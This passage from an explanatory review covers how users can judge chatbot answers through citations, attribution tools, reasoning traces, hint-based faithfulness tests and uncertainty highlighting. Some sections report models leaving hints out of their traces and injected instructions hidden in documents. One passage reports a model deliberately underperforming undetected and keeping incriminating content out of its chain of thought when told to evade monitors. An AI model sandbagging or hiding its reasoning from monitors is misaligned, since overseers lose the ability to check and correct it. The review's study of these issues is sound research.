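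The paragraphs and the explanations seemed equally useful. Workers were 73% accurate with paragraphs, 74% with explanations and 59% with neither, and reading took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 with paragraphs. But GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, so workers could have done slightly better by copying it every time. The averages also combine very different results for the claims GPT-3.5 judged correctly and those it judged incorrectly.

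| Workers' accuracy | Claim only | Paragraphs | Explanation | Both sides | Paragraphs and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When GPT-3.5's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| When GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% | 43% |

When the verdict was wrong, people who read the explanation did worse than chance. Those who rejected a wrong verdict had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself, which fits the result from the Theta experiment. Showing people arguments for both sides removed most of the overreliance, but it also made them less accurate when the original verdict was right, because GPT-3.5 could generate convincing arguments for a false conclusion.

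Workers who saw the paragraphs alongside the explanation still did worse on wrong verdicts than people who saw the paragraphs alone, even though they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim and so evidently read the paragraphs. In the Theta experiment, adding an explanation to links similarly raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Fluent explanations seem to make sources less effective at protecting people from errors.

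GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the groups were small, so the exact figures do not apply to current chatbots. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such claims, but they presumably write more convincing justifications for the mistakes they make.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

If explanations make people follow advice more often, a system could show them only to people who are too sceptical. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants made a decision, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

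These ratings predicted how the doctors would treat the next piece of advice. When the doctors had first chosen a different diagnosis from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive system showed a supporting explanation when trust was 4 or lower, and reasons the advice might be wrong when trust was above 8. At low trust, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% and improved final accuracy by 10–19%, depending on the task. At high trust, the counterarguments reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Always showing supporting explanations did not produce similar gains and made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also helped people whose trust was high.

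These results would be hard to reproduce in an ordinary chatbot, where users don't rate their trust after every answer and rarely learn whether the answer was right. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from people's interactions alone, but their estimates weren't accurate enough to detect when trust was low or high.

The experiment is also a real example of the case Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, in which a display helps people without being faithful. The simulated AI picked its answers by weighted random choice, and GPT-4o had already written an explanation supporting each option. The paper reports that the approach also works with a real language model.

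### How often links support the text

The links in the Theta experiment led to real and relevant pages, but audits of working systems suggest that users cannot count on this. *DeepTRACE* (2025) examined AI search engines and deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. It found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other benchmarks. On one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On the other, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality.

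When chatbots answer difficult scientific questions, the sources they cite may partly support a claim more often than they fail to support it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers in three models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports another audit that classified about 11% of 98,020 individual claims as insufficiently supported.

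These percentages are not directly comparable, because the audits count different things. If an answer contains ten claims and two links, and both linked pages support the claims beside them, its citation accuracy is 100% even though eight claims have no source. Counting partial support as success also raises the rate in *OpenBioRQ* from 37% to 84%. Language models do some of the judging, which adds errors. In all the audits, however, a working link to a real page is weak evidence for the sentence next to it. A user usually has to open the page and find the relevant passage to know whether it supports the claim.

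Whether an answer has links to check depends partly on the model. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. More searching did not guarantee better answers. On the prompts for which each model chose to search, an automated judge scored GPT-5.3-chat's factuality at 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

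### Whether links raise trust by themselves

Links can make an answer seem better even to people who don't open them. When the chatbot Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised participants' confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. Their rating of how well the reply justified its answer rose from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, although they opened a link in only 27.9% of these cases. Some participants wrote that they found an answer more credible simply because it had sources, and 29 wrote that they had gone against the chatbot when it gave no sources.

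The same links also reduced agreement with wrong answers, so the extra confidence is not simple evidence of misplaced trust. Some of it came from people who had checked a page and correctly rejected the answer. The experiment included no replies with broken or irrelevant links, where the mere presence of a citation could do the most harm. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites experimental evidence that citations can increase trust even when they provide weak support. Links therefore probably raise trust to some extent regardless of their quality, but the Theta experiment cannot show by how much.

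### Sources and doubts in everyday conversations

An answer can also sound well sourced without a link. For example, a chatbot might write "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" without linking to the notice. Biswas and Lin measured how common this is in 489,283 pairs of a chatbot answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two collections of conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, that users had shared publicly or agreed to provide.

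In 368,644 pairs of a chatbot answer and the user's reply, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of these answers, 31.9% invoked an outside authority, such as research, experts or an official report, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for a source or confirmation, disputed the answer or proposed a correction.

The gap between references to authority and links is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The software detected references to authority by matching words and phrases, and a small manual review found that only 67% of the matches were correct. At that rate, the 31.9% figure would fall to about 21%. The records also don't preserve every link that users saw. In the Perplexity data, 39.8% of the answers with citation-like wording had no surviving web address or other source record, even though Perplexity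 is a search product.

The figure for checking and challenging needs similar caution. A language model classified the users' replies, and one person who reviewed 200 from each category agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. Nobody measured how many such replies the classifier had missed. More importantly, the data don't include clicks or any checking outside the conversation. Someone who opened a link, read the page and continued with another question would count as accepting the answer, and someone who left without replying would not be counted. The 28.7% therefore covers only doubt that users expressed in the conversation, and the true rate of verification could be quite different.

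Users were more likely both to check and to challenge an answer when it contained a web address. The links may not have caused this, since people who already doubt a chatbot may be more likely to ask it for links. In general, the features of an answer predicted what the user did next only slightly better than chance.

### Sources that support and sources that cause

Even a link that fully supports a sentence may not show where the sentence came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to make it. If a chatbot misreads a sentence in a news article and states something false, the misread sentence caused the statement, but no source supports it.

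A list of links can also leave out pages that mattered. Amani and colleagues traced a non-trivial share of the claims in chatbot answers to pages that a search returned but the answers did not cite.

ContextCite estimates causes much as the word-removal method LIME does, by fitting a sum of weights to the results of random removals. But it usually removes whole sentences from the documents that the model received. The user selects a statement in the answer, and the software computes the probability that the model would write the same statement after reading each altered copy of the documents. It does not have to generate new answers, because a language model can assign a probability to any given text. The fitted formula is:

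log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the statement, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score, and b is a constant. The left side is the log-odds of the statement, which suits a sum better than a probability does because it can take any value, not just those between 0 and 1.

To choose the weights, the software uses a method called LASSO, which minimises

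average squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The second term penalises every non-zero weight, so a sentence only gets a score if it improves the fit enough. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting model is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this works because a language model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage, so the software can use fewer altered copies than there are sources. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 copies for a text of 98 sentences.

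In a made-up example, a chatbot reads a museum's website and writes that the museum is closed on Mondays. The site contains sentence A, "We are closed on Mondays", and sentence B, "We open from Tuesday to Sunday". Either sentence alone is enough for the model to give this answer. Without the penalty, the best fit gives each sentence a score of 3, with b = −2.5.

| Sentences present | Actual probability | Actual log-odds | Fitted log-odds | Fitted probability |
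|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 2 | 3.5 | 97% |
| Only A, or only B | 88% | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Neither | 2% | −4 | −2.5 | 8% |

When either of two sentences on a page is enough to support the answer, removing one sentence at a time makes neither seem to matter, because the other is still there. Random removal correctly identifies both. But the formula underestimates the answer's probability when only one is present, because a sum cannot represent that either sentence is enough.

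Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how much the probability of the statement fell. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives. Attention weights came close with one model but did poorly with the other. In a separate test, they hid instructions in documents to manipulate the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This could help users, because an ordinary citation would be unlikely to reveal such an attack.

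The method is not yet ready to be a consumer product because it requires dozens of extra computations for each answer and access to the model's probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots don't normally have. In the ContextCite experiments, a language model judged its own answers more accurately when it received only the highest-scoring sentences, but the experiments did not test whether people would. ContextCite also covers only the text that the model received with the question. If no sentence has much effect, the statement probably came from training, and finding matching training text requires a different kind of tool.

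### Stored personal context

The text ChatGPT receives can include stored details about the user. OpenAI's Memory Sources, a 2026 feature, shows which of these details ChatGPT used for an answer. Web links cannot show this. If a restaurant recommendation seems oddly narrow, for example, the user might find an old note saying they are vegetarian and correct it.

But a list of stored details doesn't show how they affected the answer. The note about vegetarian food might have determined the choice of restaurant, changed one adjective or made no difference. The list also doesn't show how much the note mattered compared with the wording of the question or what the model learned in training. A user could delete the note and ask again, which would be a crude version of ContextCite's test. But the same prompt can produce different answers, so the user would have to ask several times with the note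 and several times without it to judge whether it made a difference.

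## Visible reasoning steps

Many chatbots write out intermediate steps before answering a difficult question. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Because the trace comes before the answer, it can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward.

A reasoning trace looks more like a record of why the model gave its answer than any other display ordinary users see. It also reads like a person's working notes, with doubts, corrections and abandoned attempts. But this doesn't prove that the written steps determined the answer. Many users also never see the trace itself.

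### Traces, summaries and action logs

The text that appears under a label such as "thinking" is often a summary of the model's reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary. The companies withhold the original trace partly for commercial reasons. If the trace contains a multiplication error and the summary only mentions "calculating the total cost", the user cannot see the error. A summary can also describe a trace accurately when the trace itself is unfaithful to the model's reasoning, so a user who relies on the summary depends on both being sound.

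Agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks such as searching the web or editing files, can also display a log of their actions. If an agent books a train ticket, the log might show that it searched for Friday trains, opened one timetable, selected the 9:40 and paid €62. The software around the model can record these actions as they happen, so the log doesn't depend on the model's description of them. This makes the log better evidence of what the agent did than a reasoning trace, but it doesn't show why the agent chose the 9:40 over a cheaper train at 10:15.

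A trace might give a reason for the choice, and the log can sometimes show that the reason is false. If the trace mentions comparing prices on two websites but the log contains a visit to only one, the model never made the comparison. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes internal monitoring of the model's full trajectories, including its chains of thought. Users who see only a summary and a partial list of actions cannot compare the full reasoning with everything the model did.

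### Why writing steps can improve an answer

Early chain-of-thought prompts included worked examples. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes how such prompts improved results on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems by leading the model to break each problem into smaller parts. Developers now also train models to write long reasoning traces without examples in the prompt.

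Writing out steps helps a model because it can use earlier results in later computation. Suppose a school has 36 pencils and buys 17 boxes of 24, and a model is asked for the total. To answer immediately, the model has to multiply and add in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes "17 × 24 = 408", a later pass can take 408 from the text and only has to add 36. A model with 60 layers can carry out at most 60 layers of computation in sequence before it writes its first token. With a trace of 100 tokens, the sequence can be up to about 6,000 layers long.

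This longer sequence depends on the written tokens. In a standard model, a later position can use activations from earlier positions, but each layer receives only what the layers below it have computed. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token, so the text works as a kind of scratch paper.

However, the model carries out 60 layers of computation for every token, and none of this appears in the text. On an easy question, that computation may settle the answer before the trace begins. Palod and colleagues also cite research in which models could produce correct answers even when their traces were not meaningful to a reader. Better answers are therefore evidence that writing a trace helps the model, but not that the trace is a sound argument or a complete account of the model's computation.

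### How a hint test works

Researchers have no list of a model's true reasons to compare with its trace, but they can add a reason and check whether the trace mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If a model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a complete trace should mention the hint.

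In a made-up example, an experimenter asks a model which of Jupiter, Saturn, Earth and Mars has the shortest day. The model correctly picks Jupiter. The experimenter then adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is Saturn.

| Answer with the hint | What the trace contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | Anything | The hint did not change the answer, so the case is left out |
| Mars | Anything | The answer changed, but not to the hinted option, so the case is left out |
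| Saturn | The professor's opinion, given as a reason | The trace acknowledges the hint |
| Saturn | Only that Saturn is a gas giant and spins quickly | The trace does not acknowledge the hint |

Saturn does spin quickly, so a user could read the trace in the last row, find a true statement and never suspect that the professor's opinion had changed the answer.

The faithfulness rate is

answers that switched to the hinted option and whose traces acknowledge the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option

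If 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 21 of those 30 traces acknowledge the hint, the rate is 70%. The other 70 questions don't affect it. The rate therefore measures how often traces reveal one known influence when it changes the answer, which is much narrower than whether traces are faithful in general.

### How often traces acknowledge the hint

Young summarizes three earlier studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that misleading features of a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, shortened Claude's reasoning or inserted mistakes into it and found that the effect on the final answer varied considerably between tasks. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that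 had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights, including several released in late 2025 or early 2026. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One kind of hint only rearranged the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five added text and led models to switch to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, about a third of the attempts.

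Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each of these traces depended on the hint to reach its answer. By this measure, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's rate was almost unrelated to the number of weights it used for each token. Young also used another method, which searched each trace for telltale phrases and sent any trace without them to a panel of three language models.

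| What the hint claimed | Rate according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
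| All five hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points on the same traces. The phrase search counted any trace that mentioned what the professor believes, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the opinion affected the conclusion. A mention could still help a user by showing that the model had taken in the opinion, but it doesn't show how much the opinion mattered. As Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, a single percentage is not an objective property of a model.

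This makes it difficult to tell whether traces have become more faithful. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The earlier figure therefore shouldn't be used as a baseline for measuring progress.

In a separate count, telltale words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as models systematically suppressing the information. Some of the gap may arise simply because a short answer leaves out most of what is in a long trace. In either case, users who read only the answer would usually miss the hint, and those who read a summary would see it only if the summary kept it.

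Hint tests are harder to interpret for the newest commercial models. Outsiders generally see only a summary of the reasoning, so a hint that the summary omits might still appear in the full trace. Recent Claude models also follow wrong hints less often than the ones Chen and colleagues tested, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

OpenAI can examine the original traces of its own models. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra deliberately underperformed without the monitors detecting it. These results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they indicate what it can leave out when told to, not how often it does so in ordinary conversations.

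### Omission and unfaithfulness

A trace can leave out the hint and still describe steps that affected the answer. In the planet example, the professor's opinion might make the model write about Saturn first, and the sentence about Saturn's rapid spin might then lead the model to choose Saturn. The hint would then have affected the answer through the trace.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) presents evidence that a hint can change a model's answer through the reasoning trace without being mentioned in it. The paper used a statistical method that separates influence passing through the trace from influence that bypasses it. Many of the traces that failed the hint test, more than half in some models, were faithful by other measures. When models were given more computing power, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings.

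The objection is convincing as a criticism of the test, although the evidence comes partly from small models with 3 to 8 billion weights answering fairly short questions. It is less reassuring for users, because someone who wants to know why the model chose Saturn would still not learn about the professor, even if the other steps were genuine. The paper claims only that leaving out a hint is not enough to prove a trace unfaithful, and does not claim that all traces are faithful.

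A tool could instead compare the trace with the model's activations. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates the internal computation at each token of a trace into words, then trains a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. Such a tool could identify a suspicious step instead of giving the whole trace a single score. But it requires access to the model's internals, and its translations would themselves have to be faithful.

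### When the text has to carry the computation

Most hint tests make it easy for a model to leave something out of its written reasoning. Copying an answer from a hint takes very little computation, so the model can use the hint without mentioning it. Making a timetable for 12 exams with conflicting rooms and students takes much more. If the computation is too long for one pass through the layers, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can then examine.

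Experiments with harder hints support this argument. Models often use a simple hint without mentioning it, but they rarely do so when the hint requires a multi-step calculation. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that require less reasoning.

A trace is therefore probably better evidence about a long calculation than about a short judgment. Even in a long calculation, though, the model only has to write out the intermediate results it cannot compute internally. The trace may leave out why the model chose a particular method or preferred one acceptable timetable to another.

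The argument also depends on the model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can send activations through the same layers repeatedly and so compute for longer without writing tokens in between. According to Fortune, several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard to keep chains of thought monitorable.

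The existing tests cover only a small part of what people ask chatbots. They mostly use exam questions with a few fixed options, where an experimenter can easily see when the model switches answers. Requests for travel advice, help with a letter or an opinion about a medical symptom don't have such clear alternatives. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which may make traces look more complete than they normally are. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

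### What a reader can check

Users can spot some errors in a trace without knowing anything about the model's internals. Suppose someone asks what a weekend trip would cost, and the trace is based on two travellers and calculates three nights at €120 as €320. The user may know that only one person is travelling and can work out that the hotel would cost €360. They can then correct the assumption and the arithmetic and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the faulty steps may not have determined it, although one repeated answer is weak evidence.

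If a reader can verify every step of a reasoning trace, the trace is a good argument for the answer. But it doesn't show that the model reached the answer for those reasons. For example, a chatbot might recommend a hotel and correctly mention its price and location, even though the deciding factor was that the hotel appeared first in the search results.

### Whether readers notice flawed reasoning

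These checks only help if people carry them out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 online workers. Each worker saw a picture and short text describing a social situation, along with a model's judgment of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and its reasoning. The study used 400 situations, each with one model response that reached the benchmark's verdict and one that reached the opposite.

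The researchers started with reasoning written by GPT-4V and checked that it was free of errors. They left some of it unchanged and added one of three types of error to each of the other examples. An omission removed an important premise or step, a contradiction made the reasoning inconsistent, and a hallucination added a detail that was not in the picture or text. Participants answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

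| Type of reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants noticed most contradictions and hallucinations but missed about 60% of the omissions. Some of those who detected an omission may have been guessing, since 15.5% also reported an error in the clean reasoning. Omissions were also the most common error in reasoning that six models produced without planted mistakes. In hint tests, a trace that leaves out the hint has the same kind of gap, which readers tend to miss.

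Trust was strongly correlated with agreement with the verdict, at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Park and colleagues conclude that trust mainly reflected whether people agreed with the verdict, not whether the reasoning was sound. The correlation doesn't prove that agreement caused trust, since the same person gave both ratings one after the other. The quality of the reasoning still mattered when people noticed a problem. Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who didn't. The average for clean reasoning was 3.23, so an unnoticed error had almost no effect on trust.

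Confident wording made participants less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 40.5% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "definitely", 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with words such as "might". These averages appear to include reasoning without errors, so part of the difference could come from fewer false alarms. Trust and agreement hardly changed with the wording.

Errors may have been harder to find in moral judgments than in a calculation, because moral judgments often have no answer readers can check. Some people may also have thought an omitted step too obvious to mention. On the other hand, the question about errors prompted participants to look for them, which a chatbot normally doesn't do.

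Asking another model to check the reasoning helped only partly. In the main comparison, six models detected 30–68% of the omissions and 70–94% of the contradictions. Prompting specifically for omissions raised their detection to 90% in a further test, but also produced false alarms for half of the clean reasoning.

### Whether a displayed trace improves decisions

Palod and colleagues compared people who saw a trace with people who saw only an answer. They recruited about 25 high-school graduates for each of five displays and gave each participant eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of the problems correctly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

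One group saw only R1's answer, another also saw its full trace, and a third saw a summary written by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups saw after-the-fact explanations from a different model, DeepSeek V3, that argued either for the answer or for both sides.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | Argument for | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
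| Accepted wrong answers | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 53.8% | 60.4% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| Display rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer | – | 56.5% | 64.0% | 83.0% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, but they accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. However, the full trace didn't help people reject wrong answers either, and they still accepted more than half of them. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary written explanations, unlike the full trace, increased reliance on both correct and wrong answers.

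Showing arguments for both sides gave the best result on wrong answers, but the advantage could easily be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% would be about one standard error if those judgments were independent. The increase from 60.4% to 75.0% for correct answers with a trace is about two standard errors, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

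The last row of the table illustrates the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Participants most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though another model wrote it afterwards. They gave R1's own trace the lowest rating. When participants found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing trace may therefore have served as a warning, although the difficulty of the problem could also explain the pattern.

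*LLM4Trust* (2026), a smaller study, reported a clearer benefit. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. These figures don't separate correct explanations from incorrect ones, so the volunteers may simply have followed a model that was usually right.

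In an August 2026 study, Schröppel tested whether a better layout would help by dividing the reasoning into self-contained steps with labelled goals, premises and results. Users could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on, or correct it and have the model regenerate the rest. A control group saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. All participants checked Llama 3.3 70B's solutions to four mathematical word problems, two of which it had solved correctly.

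The experiment recruited 122 people and kept 80 after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text. The 37 who used the structured version rated it significantly higher for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43) than the control group rated ordinary reasoning. Trust did not differ significantly (6.13 against 6.03). Performance did not differ significantly either, though the averages favoured the control group, which correctly judged 68% of the initial answers, compared with 62% for users of the structured version.

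The structured version did not improve corrections either. Only 13 of the 37 people who used it correctly recognised a mistake in an initial answer, compared with 24 of the 43 in the control group, who saw ordinary reasoning. Among those who did, feedback led to a correct new answer 36% of the time with the structured version and 60% with ordinary reasoning, but the difference was not significant in such small groups. The structured traces were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have offset the benefit of the clearer layout. Both groups saw reasoning steps, so the experiment did not test whether either format was better than showing the answer alone.

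## Colour coding for uncertain passages

Readers miss many errors when they search a whole answer or reasoning trace unaided. Some interfaces narrow the search by colouring the words or phrases that are most likely to be wrong. In an answer about a bridge, for example, the opening date might appear in orange and everything else in plain text.

An orange highlight on a date means the reader should check it, but doesn't show why the model wrote that date. Colour coding can look much like a heatmap of influential words, but it marks the answer instead of the prompt. The colours can come from several signals, each of which misses different errors.

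### Token probability

The simplest signal is the probability the model gave each token when generating it. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating transparency, treats low values as a sign that the model may be inventing something. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so colouring the text adds almost no computation. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues mention in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) that OpenAI's online playground for developers had an option to highlight tokens with high or low probability.

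A token's probability reflects the model's confidence in the wording as well as in the fact. Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the model gives "George" a probability of 50% as the first word, "Mary" 30% and "The" 20%. These could lead to "George Eliot", "Mary Ann Evans" (Eliot's real name) and "The author was George Eliot". All three answers are correct, but a display that coloured every token below 60% would mark the first word of each. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the same problem in code, where a new variable can have many reasonable names, so each name has a low probability.

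A false statement can also have a high probability. If a model has wrongly started a film director's name with "Steven", it may give "Spielberg" a probability of 98%, because it calculates each word's probability given the words before it. Only "Steven" might then appear in colour. If the model has learned a common misconception, the whole sentence might appear without colour.

### Agreement among repeated answers

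Another signal is whether the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used a version of this called semantic entropy to detect hallucinations. The software collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. To decide whether two answers mean the same thing, it can use a language model to check whether each implies the other.

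In its simplest form, the formula is

H = −Σ p(m) ln p(m)

where the sum runs over the different meanings m, and p(m) is the share of answers with that meaning. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If all the answers agree, the entropy is 0. If ten answers have ten different meanings, it is ln 10, or about 2.30.

Suppose seven of ten answers mean that the bridge opened in 1932 and three mean 1934:

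H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats

If all ten answers are 1932, the entropy is 0, even if the bridge opened in 1930. Semantic entropy detects inconsistency, so it misses an error that the model repeats in every answer.

Semantic entropy solves the problem with *Middlemarch*. The three possible first words have an entropy of 1.03 nats, but all lead to the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is 0.

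The number describes the model's answers to a question, not the particular answer on the screen, so a user who sees 1932 and another who sees 1934 would get the same warning. Small samples can also miss uncertainty. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, ten samples will still all agree about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

For a long answer, the software has to separate the individual claims and test each one. With 20 claims and ten samples per claim, the model must generate 200 extra short answers. A user can do a rough version of this check by asking an important question again in several new chats and comparing the answers.

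### Factuality scores and trained detectors

A second model can instead check the answer against outside documents. It usually splits the answer into short statements called atomic facts, looks for evidence about each and gives each a factuality score. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) describes a tool that does this with evidence from the web and lets users examine the individual claims and the intermediate steps. This kind of check can catch an error that the answering model repeats every time. But according to the paper, the tool can also make mistakes, since it relies on models at several steps.

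Even splitting the text into facts can cause errors. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions "her car" without making clear whose car it is. People and models can extract different facts from such a sentence, so a checker might mark as false a claim that the answer never made.

Developers can also train a probe to detect invented facts, such as non-existent court cases, from the model's activations. The probe can score each token as the model writes, without generating extra answers or searching the web, which makes it well suited to live colour coding. But, like gradient heatmaps, it requires access to the model's internals. It may also miss a falsehood that the model learned as true in training, because the activations may resemble those for a real fact.

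### Calibration and the choice of threshold

Whatever the signal, a display that shows "80%" should be right about 80% of the time. A confidence score with this property is calibrated. To test it, researchers group statements with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its statements that are true. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in group b − average score in group b|

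where n_b is the number of statements in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 statements a score of 90% and 40 statements a score of 60%. If 48 of the first group are true (80%) and 24 of the second (60%), the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A developer could correct this by displaying 80% instead of 90%, but the correction might not work for questions on another subject.

A calibrated score is useful for colouring only if it also separates true statements from false ones. In this example, 72 of the 100 statements are true, so a score of 72% for every statement would have no calibration error, but every statement would be the same colour.

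Most displays need a threshold for deciding what to colour. Suppose a model's answers contain 200 statements, 20 of them false, and a detector colours 15 of the false statements and 18 of the true ones.

| | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured | 18 | 15 | 45% |
| Plain | 162 | 5 | 3% |
| All statements | 180 | 20 | 10% |

The detector colours only 10% of the true statements, but these make up 18 of its 33 warnings, so more than half are false alarms. A user who checks all 33 coloured statements will still find 15 errors, compared with about three in 33 statements chosen at random. Lowering the threshold for doubt would catch more errors but also colour more true statements.

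### Highlights in computer code

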